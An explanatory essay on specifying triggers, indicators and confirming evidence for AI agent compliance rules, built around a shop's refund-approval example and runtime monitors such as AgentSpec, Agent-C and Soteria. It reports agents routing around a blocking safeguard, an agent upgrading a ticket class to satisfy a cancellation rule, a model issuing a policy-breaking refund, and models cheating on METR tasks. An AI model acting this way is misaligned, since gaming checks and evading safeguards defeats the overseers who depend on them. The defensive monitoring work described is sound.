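The success path also needs adapting. An agent can normally comply with a criterion that forbids an action, such as sending a refund without approval, by waiting. A criterion that requires an action by a deadline may become impossible to meet if a service goes down. The exam writer can arrange the scenario to avoid this, but someone writing for a deployed agent has to specify what the agent should do when it can't take the required action.

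### Choosing which actions to cover

A criterion takes effort to write and check, so a firm can't sensibly write one for every tool call. The NRC chooses tasks mainly by severity, and a typical operating test has only six to ten of them. For an agent, it also makes sense to consider whether someone can reverse an action and how often it happens.

Severity depends on the worst damage the action could do with the access the agent has. An agent that normally pays small invoices could still empty an account if nothing limits the amount. Reversibility depends on who can undo the action, how long they have and what it costs. A firm can restore a deleted file if it has a recent backup, but it can't make a recipient forget a confidential email. Frequency matters because small losses add up, and because requiring approval for a common action can create more requests than people can review.

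A severe, irreversible action deserves a criterion even if it is rare. For a minor action that is easy to undo, occasional spot checks may be enough unless it happens thousands of times a day. Reversibility should affect which actions get a criterion, but it should not excuse a failure afterwards. Under the NRC's rules, an applicant who creates a threat to plant safety has created a critical task even if the crew then repairs the damage.

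In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2021) proposed a way to automate part of this choice. A model scores each action from 0 to 1 for its potential harm, and the agent asks a person for permission if the score exceeds a threshold. An instruction to send a secret military report to "B.M." should score high without the model having to determine whether B.M. is a colleague or an enemy. Because the scoring is this simple, the agent may also ask unnecessarily for permission to add detergent to the laundry.

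Spielberg and Azaria suggest setting the threshold by asking several people which actions in a sample should need permission. The threshold is the highest score that still catches, for example, 95% of those actions. This gives the number a documented basis, which the arbitrary time limits in the reactor exams lacked. But the remaining 5% would go ahead without permission, and they could include some of the most harmful. Spielberg and Azaria didn't build a scoring model, so the paper has no evidence of how well one would work. The agent would also be responsible for asking permission, so someone else would need to check that it had asked.

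A firm can make a first selection by hand, starting with the tools its agent can call and asking how severe, reversible and frequent each resulting action would be. The NRC's review recommended going through the emergency procedures in a similar way, after auditors found two tasks that met the definition of a critical task but that exam writers had not marked. A list of tools can still miss some actions, because an agent with a general tool for running commands may be able to delete files, send data and change settings. The firm has to consider each of these actions separately.

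Ease of measurement is a poor reason to choose an action to check. The NRC similarly says that its limits help examiners judge a critical task but don't make the task critical. A firm could measure the length of an agent's emails accurately without learning whether they went to the right people.

### A refund criterion

In this invented example, a shop uses an agent to issue refunds. A person must approve any refund above $500 before it is issued. The approval must name the order and the amount, and it is valid for 24 hours.

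The shop issues 2,000 refunds a month. Of these, 1,960 are for $500 or less and average $40, while the other 40 average $900. The large refunds make up 2% of refunds but nearly a third of the money. A manager who approves only the large ones makes about two decisions per working day. Approving every refund would mean about 95 a day, and the manager would probably stop looking at each one carefully. The shop records this as its reason for the $500 threshold.

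The threshold doesn't cover every loss. If 2% of refunds in each group were wrong, the wrong small refunds would cost the shop about $1,570 a month and the wrong large ones about $720. The shop could use another criterion for small refunds, such as a limit on their daily total. Approval is more useful for large refunds because one mistake costs as much as 22 average small refunds, and the customer may not return the money.

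The limit is 24 hours because the shop's warehouse updates its list of returned goods once a day, so an older approval could be based on outdated information. The agent normally issues an approved refund within minutes, so the limit leaves plenty of time to recover from a short failure of the payment service.

| Part | Refund criterion |
|---|---|
| Reason for covering the action | A mistaken large refund is costly and hard to recover |
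| Triggering condition | The agent requests a refund above $500 |
| Indicator | A person's approval names the same order and amount |
| Limits | The approval comes before the refund and is no more than 24 hours old |
| Confirming feedback | A record from outside the agent and its harness shows that the refund reached the customer |
| How the agent can pass | It gets a valid approval, or withdraws the request before any money moves |
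| How the agent can fail | It has the technical means to request a refund and let it go ahead without approval |

Suppose a manager approves a $740 refund for one order at 3 p.m. on Monday. If the agent issues that refund at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, it meets the criterion. If it waits until Wednesday morning, it needs a new approval, even if the customer is clearly entitled to the money.

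## Specifying the triggering condition

In the shop's refund criterion, the triggering condition is a request for a refund above $500. If the checker misses such a request, nobody compares it with an approval, and the refund counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The criterion's writer therefore also has to choose a record that shows when the trigger occurs, and that record should come from outside the agent and its harness.

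### Kinds of trigger

A criterion's simplest trigger is a single tool call, but the trigger can also be the state of another system, a series of events, or an expected event that didn't happen. In the examples below, every refund request passes through a gateway that the shop's finance team runs and that logs each request.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed tool call | The agent requests a refund above $500 | The gateway's request log |
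| State of an outside system | The fraud team has put the customer's account on hold | The fraud team's database, with the time of each change |
| Sequence of earlier events | A refund request follows a change to the customer's bank details | The account system's change log and the gateway's log, matched by customer |
| Running total | Refunds on one order add up to more than $500 | The payment company's ledger, added up by order |
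| Elapsed time | The agent has kept an order locked for an hour | The order system's entry for the lock, and a clock outside the harness |
| Absence of an expected event | Three days after an approval, no refund has gone out | The approval in the authorization server's log, with no matching entry in the payment company's ledger |

The gateway can only log requests that reach it. If the harness blocks a refund request before then, a checker who wants to know what the agent attempted needs a copy of the model's output from another source, such as the model's provider or a proxy between the provider and the harness.

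If the triggering condition is a state, the record has to include the state's history. An account that is on hold today may not have been on hold when the agent issued the refund, and a database that stores only the current value can't show whether it was.

A sequence of events often involves several systems, so the checker needs a shared identifier, such as a customer number, and clocks that agree closely enough to put the events in order. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole run, because a rule applied to one request at a time can't depend on what came before.

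A missing event is the hardest trigger to detect because it leaves no log entry. The checker needs a record showing that the event is due, a record where the event should appear, and a timer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that can end a session with an error if the model tries to finish while tool calls are still pending. This catches some omissions, but a session that crashes or stays open would never reach the check, whereas a timer outside the harness would still run out.

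### AgentSpec, a language for rules with triggers

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small programming language for rules that apply while an agent is running. In their first example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means a son who regularly receives money, but the agent could one day pay a different Bob, such as a new employee. This rule makes the agent ask before it sends money outside the family:

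```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The `trigger` line names the event, here a transfer that the agent has proposed but the harness hasn't yet carried out. Other rules can trigger on a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task.

When the event occurs, AgentSpec runs the tests on the `check` line, called predicates. Each predicate is true or false. The exclamation mark means "not", so this one is true if the recipient isn't a family member. A rule with several predicates takes effect only if all of them are true.

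AgentSpec then carries out the `enforce` line. In this example it pauses and asks the user, but a rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to re-examine its plan. If the recipient is a family member, AgentSpec lets the transfer go ahead without asking the user.

A rule for the shop would use a refund request as its trigger and "amount above $500" as a predicate. A criterion combines both in its triggering condition. A predicate can take the run's history as input, but AgentSpec mainly constrains individual actions. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) contrasts this with Agent-C, which constrains sequences of tool calls.

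Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, first with human-written rules and then with rules from OpenAI's o1 model.

| Agent | Test | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 750 risky instructions in 25 categories | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Caught 87.26% of risky cases |
| Robot | 250 risky tasks in ten categories | Prevented every hazardous task | Caught 95.56% of risky cases |
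| Self-driving car | Eight scenarios, most of them traffic violations | Prevented the problem in all eight | Prevented it in five of eight |

The paper's main result for code is that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe programs. Its rules flagged 79% of all the programs the agent tried to run, or 91% (333 of 364) after excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw in question. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

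The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed, from 58.62% without AgentSpec to 54.26% with it. They added little delay. Loading the rules took an average of 1.42 milliseconds, and checking the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 for the robot, while the agents' runs lasted 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. When a rule requires a person's input, the delay also includes the time that person takes to respond.

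Some of o1's rules were too narrow. They could miss sensitive configuration files that weren't in the examples given to o1, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Another rule was too broad. In response to a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely, o1 banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. The paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for the robot rules. But it also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which most researchers would call recall, so it is unclear how many safe actions the rules blocked.

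For the code agent, Wang and colleagues based the hand-written rules on the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the results are better evidence about known dangers than unfamiliar ones. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and placed AgentSpec's among those at moderate risk of bias, partly because nobody had independently replicated them.

AgentSpec detects its triggers through hooks in LangChain, the software that ran the agent loop. The hooks let it stop an action before it happens, but its list of the times a rule applied would still be self-report.

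### Counting triggers from outside

Suppose the shop's order system records 200 refunds above $500 over five months, but the agent's log lists only 188. A checker finds a valid approval for each of those 188. The shop then reports that 100% of its large refunds complied, although nobody has examined the other 12.

The checker has covered 94% of the refunds (188 out of 200). The true compliance rate is between 94%, if none of the 12 missing refunds had valid approvals, and 100%, if all of them did. The 12 may not resemble the rest, because whatever kept them out of the log may also have let them skip approval. For example, the agent may have issued them through a script that its log doesn't label as a refund. The missing refunds average $900 each, or $10,800 in total.

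*AS 2315*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for financial auditors, requires an auditor looking for omitted items to select from a source that includes them. To find sales missing from the books, the auditor can start with shipping documents. Similarly, the checker in the refund example can start with the order system.

The standard also covers items that an auditor can't examine, perhaps because the documents are missing. The auditor considers whether the result would change if all of them were wrong. If the shop required 90% compliance, the 12 refunds couldn't change the result. If it required 99%, they could change it, and the checker would need to look for other evidence about them. The auditor also has to consider why the items were unavailable, since the reason may indicate a larger problem.

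The checker has to match the refunds one by one, using the order number and amount, because equal totals wouldn't prove that the log was complete. If the log had also listed 12 refunds that the payment company rejected, both totals would be 200.

The order system also has to create its own entry when it processes a refund. If the agent types the entries in, the shop is comparing two accounts that the agent wrote. If someone can issue refunds directly through the payment company's website, the order system may miss those too, so the payment company's ledger would be a better place to start.

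### Faulty triggers and their repairs

A trigger is too narrow if harmful actions can avoid it. Suppose the agent issues two $300 refunds on one order. The customer receives $600, but neither request needs approval because neither exceeds the $500 threshold. The shop can fix this by applying the threshold to the total refunded on the order, including the new request. The second refund would then need approval because it would bring the total to $600. The total should also include requests still in progress, or the gateway could accept two simultaneous $300 requests without approval.

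The agent could still split the money between two orders from the same customer. A total per customer would catch this, but it would also affect regular customers who legitimately return several items.

Triggers can also be too narrow because they name a particular tool or operation. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded runs through AgentSpec with three default rules, which covered deleting files destructively, sending data out, and accessing system files. All three applied only when the agent ran Python code. The failures it studied included agents rewriting their goals and doing unnecessary work, which rules about file operations aren't designed to catch.

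An agent may also find a way around a trigger. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of the unsafe actions that agents attempted. The agents then found other unsafe ways to proceed, and in most settings they finished fewer than one task in twenty both safely and correctly. This single study still needs independent replication, but it is a reason to put the trigger at a point that every route shares. For refunds, that could be the payment company, which has to move the money whichever tool the agent uses.

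A trigger that is too broad causes needless alarms, for example if the shop's manager had to approve every refund. The trigger can be broader when the check that follows is automated, because a program can compare each refund with the order system in milliseconds, much faster than a manager could. The shop could automatically check all refunds for duplicates and ask the manager only about the large ones.

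A trigger can also fail when it depends on the agent's own classification of a case. Suppose the shop exempts refunds that correct a double charge. If the agent decides which refunds are corrections, it also decides when the criterion applies. It could mislabel a $740 goodwill refund as a correction, even by accident, and the refund would be left off the list of cases to check. The shop can instead exempt a refund only when the payment company's ledger shows two charges for the same order.

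AgentSpec's transfer rule could have the same problem. If the test for family members uses only the name that the agent supplies, an employee called Bob could pass as the user's son. Checking the account number against a list that the user maintains would distinguish them. The agent supplies the account number too, but it can't misstate the number without changing where the money goes.

Some classifications require interpretation, such as deciding whether an email contains confidential information. A person or a separate model can read the email instead of relying on the agent's label, although they will make mistakes too.

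### Searching for missing triggers

Car engineers use "triggering condition" in a different sense. ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving functions, deals with hazards that can arise even when no part has failed. It defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to handle foreseeable misuse (ISO, 2022). In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a slower car ahead on a curve, which a radar with too narrow a field of view detects late.

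A criterion's trigger doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. A request for a $740 refund makes the criterion apply, and the agent can then comply with the criterion. A triggering condition in ISO's sense might be a customer's email to the same agent that mentions two amounts, if it leads the agent to refund the larger one by mistake.

The standard is useful here because it requires engineers to look for conditions that nobody has thought of. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that it classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. ISO also recognises that a specification may have unknown gaps. A missing trigger is one such gap. For example, the shop may have a careful rule for refunds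 but none for gift cards, so the agent could send a customer a $700 gift card without breaking any criterion.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process, in which engineers analyse the design for weaknesses and the conditions that could expose them, test vehicles on real roads, and continue monitoring after release. The shop could start its own analysis by listing every way its agent can give a customer something of value, including gift cards, replacement goods and cancelled invoices, and checking that each has a trigger.

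The shop could then run the agent on invented cases in a copy of its systems. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar method for autonomous vehicles. A program generates a scenario and runs it in a simulator. If the navigation software crosses a safety boundary, the program flags the scenario as unknown and unsafe, and engineers can use the saved layout to reproduce the failure. The shop would look for cases in which money or goods went out but no criterion applied.

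After launch, the shop could pick a random day each month and check which criterion covered each payment in the payment company's ledger. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes similar monitoring of BMW customers' cars to find hazardous scenarios that developers may have overlooked. If the shop finds a missing trigger, it can apply the new trigger to older records that contain the necessary fields.

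This search does not show that the list of triggers is complete. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, reports that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically, and Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that could fully replace testing on real roads. The shop's monthly check also misses gift cards, which cost the shop money but never appear in the payment company's ledger.

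## Specifying the indicator and its limits

The shop's refund criterion applies when the gateway's log shows a request for a refund above $500, and the checker then has to judge what the agent did. If the policy is written as "a manager must approve large refunds", a program can't evaluate "large" or decide whether an approval for a slightly different amount counts. The writer has to restate the policy as conditions on fields that the records contain, such as an order number, an amount and a time.

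### Conditions on one call

The simplest rules concern a single tool call. A precondition must hold before the call runs, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool. Its precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and its postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation number.

For the shop's refund tool, the precondition could be that the amount is above zero and no more than the customer paid. The postcondition could be that the payment company returns a refund number. A monitor can check the precondition before the call but the postcondition only afterwards. Because this postcondition covers only the tool's reply, it can be met even if the money never arrives.

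A precondition may need facts that the call itself doesn't contain. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can look them up in the tools' own databases. In one of its tests, the policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Agent-C has this precondition for the tool that processes returns:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
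  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The first line compares the proposed payment method with the one on the order, and `||` means "or". A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The second line accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". The policy allows only a card already in the customer's account, so another check has to rule out a card that belongs to someone else. The condition omits the policy's word "existing", which is easy to miss unless someone compares the two clause by clause.

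### Rules over a trace

The refund criterion depends on an earlier approval, so the checker needs a rule about the whole trace. Such rules often take the form "never" (the agent never refunds more than the customer paid), "only after" (it issues a large refund only after a person approves it) or "within a deadline" (it issues an approved refund within three days).

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order and time. Its basic form, linear temporal logic, has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The refund rule must also match order numbers across events and count hours, so it needs an extension called metric first-order temporal logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies this extension to recorded agent runs, including about 36,700 from the AgentDojo security benchmark.

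In words, the rule is that whenever a refund above $500 goes out, a person has approved the same order and amount within the previous 24 hours. In temporal logic it looks like this:

```
□ ( refund(o, a) ∧ a > 500  →  ◆[0,24h] approval(o, a) )
```

The square means "at every point in the trace", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so must the right". The diamond and its bracket mean "at some point in the past 24 hours". The letters o and a stand for the order and the amount. They appear on both sides, so the approval has to match the refund. This trace passes:

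| Time | Event | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | A manager approves $620 for order 81 | Nothing to check |
| Monday 09:30 | The agent refunds $45 on order 77 | The amount is not above $500, so no approval is necessary |
| Monday 14:00 | The agent refunds $620 on order 81 | A matching approval exists and is 4 hours 50 minutes old |

Now suppose the agent adds $30 for return postage and refunds $650 at 14:00. The program searches the previous 24 hours for a $650 approval on order 81, finds only the one for $620, and reports a violation. The manager might well have agreed to the postage. If the shop wants to allow such additions, it should write a tolerance into the rule and give the reason, as with any other limit.

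The formula allows duplicate refunds, though. If the agent refunds $620 at 14:00 and again at 14:05, both refunds match the same approval, so both pass. The shop can prevent this by also requiring that no other refund on that order has gone out since the approval. Running a draft rule on a few invented traces, including some that should fail, is an easy way to find mistakes like this.

Some limits also need arithmetic. A threshold on the total refunded per order stops the agent from splitting a large refund in two, but it requires a sum, which basic temporal logic can't compute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, makes a similar distinction. Basic temporal logic can express a rule that an alarm must fire within a fixed number of steps, but a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period is better written in a language that supports arithmetic.

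### What an unfinished trace can settle

A monitor that runs alongside an agent observes only the beginning of a trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that a monitor should treat its observations as the start of a longer history, not a complete one. This affects which verdicts it can return.

Runtime verification, the field that checks running systems against such rules, commonly uses three verdicts. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) defines the verdict as "true" if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule, "false" if every possible continuation would break it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Verdicts of true and false are therefore final. Software can turn the formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine that changes state as events arrive and outputs the current verdict, as *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent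 Systems* (2025) describes.

After the $620 refund at 14:00, the verdict on the refund rule is "inconclusive" because the next refund could still break the rule. The $650 refund then makes the verdict permanently "false".

| Rule | Can a running trace confirm it? | Can a running trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never refunds more than the customer paid | No | Yes, at the first excessive refund |
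| The refund for order 81 goes out within three days of its approval | Yes, if it goes out in time | Yes, once three days have passed without it |
| The refund for order 81 goes out eventually | Yes, when it goes out | No, because it could still come later |
| A drone reaches its destination and leaves it infinitely often | No | No |

The drone example comes from *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019). The three-day rule in the table covers a single order. One late refund would break a rule that *every* approved refund goes out within three days, but nobody can confirm that the rule holds while new approvals may still arrive.

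A rule that requires an action should have a deadline. If a shop requires its agent to unlock each order "eventually", an order that has stayed locked for a year doesn't break the rule. If the limit is an hour, a checker can find a violation once that time has passed.

"Inconclusive" also covers both a prohibition that the agent hasn't broken and a duty that it hasn't yet done. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a version with four verdicts, where the first case is "presumably true" and the second "presumably false". This would suit a manager who wants to see which refunds are still outstanding.

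More rules can be decided when a run ends. If no further events can occur, an unbroken "never" rule holds for that run, and an unmet "eventually" rule has failed. Some agent tools rely on this, including *AgentLTL* (2026), whose rule language draws on logic for finite traces and works both during a run and afterwards. But an agent's actions may continue after its session ends. For example, it could schedule a refund for the next morning and then close the session. The shop would do better to close the trace at a fixed date, after all pending refunds have cleared. Even then, a missing record can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed.

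### The distance from a limit

A pass doesn't show how close an action came to failing. Signal temporal logic, which deals with quantities that change over time, can add a numerical margin. The margin is positive when the rule holds and negative when it doesn't, and its size is the distance from the limit.

Suppose the shop caps small refunds at $4,000 a day. The daily total reaches $2,600 on Monday, $3,900 on Tuesday and $2,700 on Wednesday, so the margins are $1,400, $100 and $1,300. For a rule that must always hold, the overall margin is the smallest of these, $100. All three days pass, but three more refunds of the average size, $40, would have broken the cap on Tuesday.

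The margin measures the distance from the limit, not from actual harm, so it is only as meaningful as the limit. It also doesn't suit every field. For example, a refund either names the approved order or doesn't, and an order number with one wrong digit is no closer to correct than one with every digit wrong. If a rule combines dollars and hours, their margins need a common scale before anyone can compare them.

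### Enforcing rules on agents

Agent-C applies rules of this kind while the model is generating a tool call. It adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another.

In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera. Another safeguard, DynaGuard, uses a second language model to judge the agent's behaviour. It let the agent open her order and disclose the details before the agent had confirmed her identity. Agent-C's rule for the tool that opens orders requires that the agent has already found a user by email and that this user owns the order.

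Agent-C counts a trace as compliant if some continuation could still satisfy the rules, so any verdict except "false" counts as compliant. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves that every call Agent-C accepts keeps the trace compliant, and that a session that ends normally has satisfied all its rules.

Soteria, a system from He and colleagues, starts earlier, by checking a plan before the agent calls any tools. The model writes the plan as a set of steps and branches, and a program verifier checks that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, the verifier rejected a plan for cancelling a flight booking because it checked how old the booking was but not whether the passenger had already taken one of the flights. The agent may still depart from a good plan, so a monitor also checks each call against "never" and "only after" rules before it runs. At the end of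 the task, the monitor looks for unfinished duties, such as reading a file back after writing it.

Both systems' tests used simulated customer-service work. Soteria's also included tasks with files and documents.

| Test | Model | Runs without a violation, before and after | Tasks completed without a violation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, 115 retail tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
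| Agent-C, 17 retail tasks with a forbidden goal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5% → 100% | Not applicable |
| Soteria, 114 retail tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria, 50 airline tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria, 43 file and document tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action the customer wanted in five of the 17 tasks with a forbidden goal without Agent-C, and in none of them with it.

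The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because He and colleagues scored each run against the same rules that Soteria's monitor enforced. Anything below 100% would have meant a fault in the monitor. Agent-C's proof leads one to expect a similar result. The figures are good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but they don't show that the rules match the policy. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones.

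The two systems' rules can also conflict. For returns, Soteria accepts any payment method in the customer's profile. The PayPal account in Agent-C's test belonged to the customer, so Soteria's rule as written would allow the refund that Agent-C blocked. Each system could report full compliance on that request despite reaching opposite outcomes.

The gains in completed tasks don't depend on the systems' own rules in the same way, but some are uncertain. He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and fewer attempts at planning. Soteria completed 50.8% without a violation and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Enforcement can also reduce the number of tasks completed. Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of the file and document tasks without enforcement, including those with violations, and 18.6% under Soteria.

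Both systems can use a language model to draft the rules. On retail tasks with a small model, Agent-C got the same results with rules written by Sonnet 4.5 as with hand-written ones. But Dantas and colleagues report that on another benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a planning language had the right meaning. That language describes whole planning problems, which may be harder to write than a single rule. Still, He and colleagues had people check the drafts against each clause of the policy. This took a few hours for each set of tasks, which seems worthwhile for rules that will control refunds.

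### Testing sequences and estimating probabilities

A firm can also use temporal rules to test an agent without blocking anything. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) does this with three cooperating agents that greet users, report the weather and say goodbye. One rule is:

```
xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
```

After a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting, and the one after that must transfer control back to the weather agent. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles produced no violations. Ten runs with a small Llama model in two of the roles produced occasional violations, which the monitor flagged. The demonstration is tiny, but the method could help a firm check that an agent still follows its procedure after the model changes. Because the rule fixes which call comes next, even a harmless extra call would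 break it.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) replaces yes-or-no rules with probabilities. A developer defines the states an agent can be in. For an agent that repairs software, these include collecting information and trying a fix. AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another and uses the counts to build a statistical model called a Markov decision process. It can then estimate, for example, the probability that the agent will never write a fix, and alert someone if an estimate crosses a threshold. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no benchmark results.

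An estimate like this could help a firm decide when to stop an agent that is repeating steps without making progress. It can't replace the refund rule, which applies to each refund separately.

### Assumptions about tool results

A proof about a trace doesn't show that the entries in the trace are true. Agent-C assumes that its view of the tools' data is consistent and that no other process changes that data. In a real shop, an employee could break the second assumption by changing the payment method on an order just after the check.

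Agent-C's tests added a tool, `action_confirmed`, to record the user's approval in the trace when the policy required it. The agent calls this tool itself, so the entry is a self-report. If the model wrongly treated "I suppose I could" as consent, its call could satisfy a rule that requires confirmation, even if the logic that checks the rule is rigorous.

Soteria assumes that the tools behave as their preconditions and postconditions describe. It partly tests this by comparing each tool's reply with its postcondition, and it stops the run if they don't match. This would catch a cancellation tool that returned a booking still marked as active, but not one that returned "cancelled" without cancelling the booking.

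The weather agents' rules don't use tool results, because the monitor records each call before it runs. The agent could report sunshine during a storm and still pass. AgentGuard depends on the developer's choice of states and on the code that logs each change of state. If a test program wrongly reported success, AgentGuard would count a successful repair. One of AgentLTL's example rules requires every entity named in an agent's answer to appear in a tool result, which can expose an invented name but not a false result.

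The shop can reduce this dependence without changing its formula by taking the approvals from the authorization server and the refunds from the payment company's ledger. Neither the agent nor its harness writes these records.

### Rules that need judgement

Suppose the shop's agent emails suppliers about faulty goods, and the policy forbids these emails from disclosing anything that identifies the customer. No field in any record shows whether a description identifies someone.

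One observable proxy is whether a program finds the customer's name, address, phone number, email address or order number in an email. The check gives the same result every time, and anyone with the email and the customer database can repeat it. But it would miss "the harpist at the village church", which might identify the customer to any local reader. It could also flag a harmless email about a rose-coloured vase because the customer is called Rose.

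A language model acting as a judge could recognise the harpist as a risk and the vase as harmless. But it could give different answers to the same question, and when it approves an email, nobody can trace exactly why.

Some of the agent tests compare judges with written rules. On the ordinary retail tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard's judge raised the share of runs without a violation from 37.7% to 77.1%, but the share of tasks completed properly fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. With AgentSpec's written rules, these shares were 84.1% and 37.4%. A comparison by He and colleagues tested AgentSpec against a different judge in twelve combinations of model and test. AgentSpec had fewer runs with violations in six, the judge had fewer in four, and they tied in two.

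These tests somewhat favour written rules because the researchers scored them with rules that a program could evaluate. They provide little evidence of how well a judge would recognise an identifying description, which may have no adequate written rule.

The shop could use both methods. The program would block any email that contains the customer's details, and the judge would answer a narrow question about each remaining email, such as whether a neighbour could tell who the customer is. The shop would need to test the judge for errors, and to record the question, the model version and the answer so that someone else could dispute the result. If an email passes only the program's check, the shop can claim only that it contained none of the five listed details, which is less than the policy requires.

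### Meeting the indicator without the intended result

Proxies can also fail for actions that look easy to measure. The rules for office tasks in He et al. require an email to have text in the subject line and an "@" in the recipient's address. An email to the wrong person can pass both checks. Another rule requires any database command that deletes rows to include a `WHERE` clause, which normally limits the command to certain rows. The command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1=1` meets this requirement but deletes every order, because 1 always equals 1.

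An agent can also change the facts that a rule tests. In one airline task, a customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The policy allows cancellation for business-class tickets, among other cases. An agent without any enforcement upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome. He et al. describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

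Soteria would have blocked that run because the agent never checked whether the passenger had already flown. But an agent that made this check and looked up the booking again after the upgrade could satisfy both of Soteria's cancellation rules. A better rule would use the ticket class at the time the customer asked to cancel and ignore any later change by the agent.

Cheating can distort measurements of a model's ability in a similar way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so a reader who saw only one would have a very incomplete idea of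 what METR found.

The shop's refund rule can also fail in a more ordinary way. A refund can match its approval in every field and go out within 24 hours, yet not reach the customer because their bank account is closed.

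## Confirming that the action had its effect

An agent can receive a success message for a refund sent to a closed bank account. Three observations are easy to confuse here: that the harness sent a command, that the receiving system acknowledged it, and that the effect occurred.

| Action | Command | Acknowledgement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The harness requests the refund | The payment company returns a refund number | The customer's bank accepts the money |
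| Email | The harness submits the message | The mail system returns a success code | The message reaches the recipient's mailbox |
| File deletion | The harness runs the delete command | The command ends without an error | The file is gone from the disk |

A system can acknowledge a request and later fail to carry it out, or carry it out but have its acknowledgement lost in transit.

### The indicator light at Three Mile Island

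On March 28, 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A relief valve had opened as designed when the pressure rose, but then failed to close. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* states that control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island was more exact, finding that the indicator light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve.

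The operators relied on the light and overlooked other signs, and cooling water flowed out through the open valve for more than two hours. They also cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared the system was filling completely. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged without that cut, even with the valve stuck open, so the light was only one of several causes.

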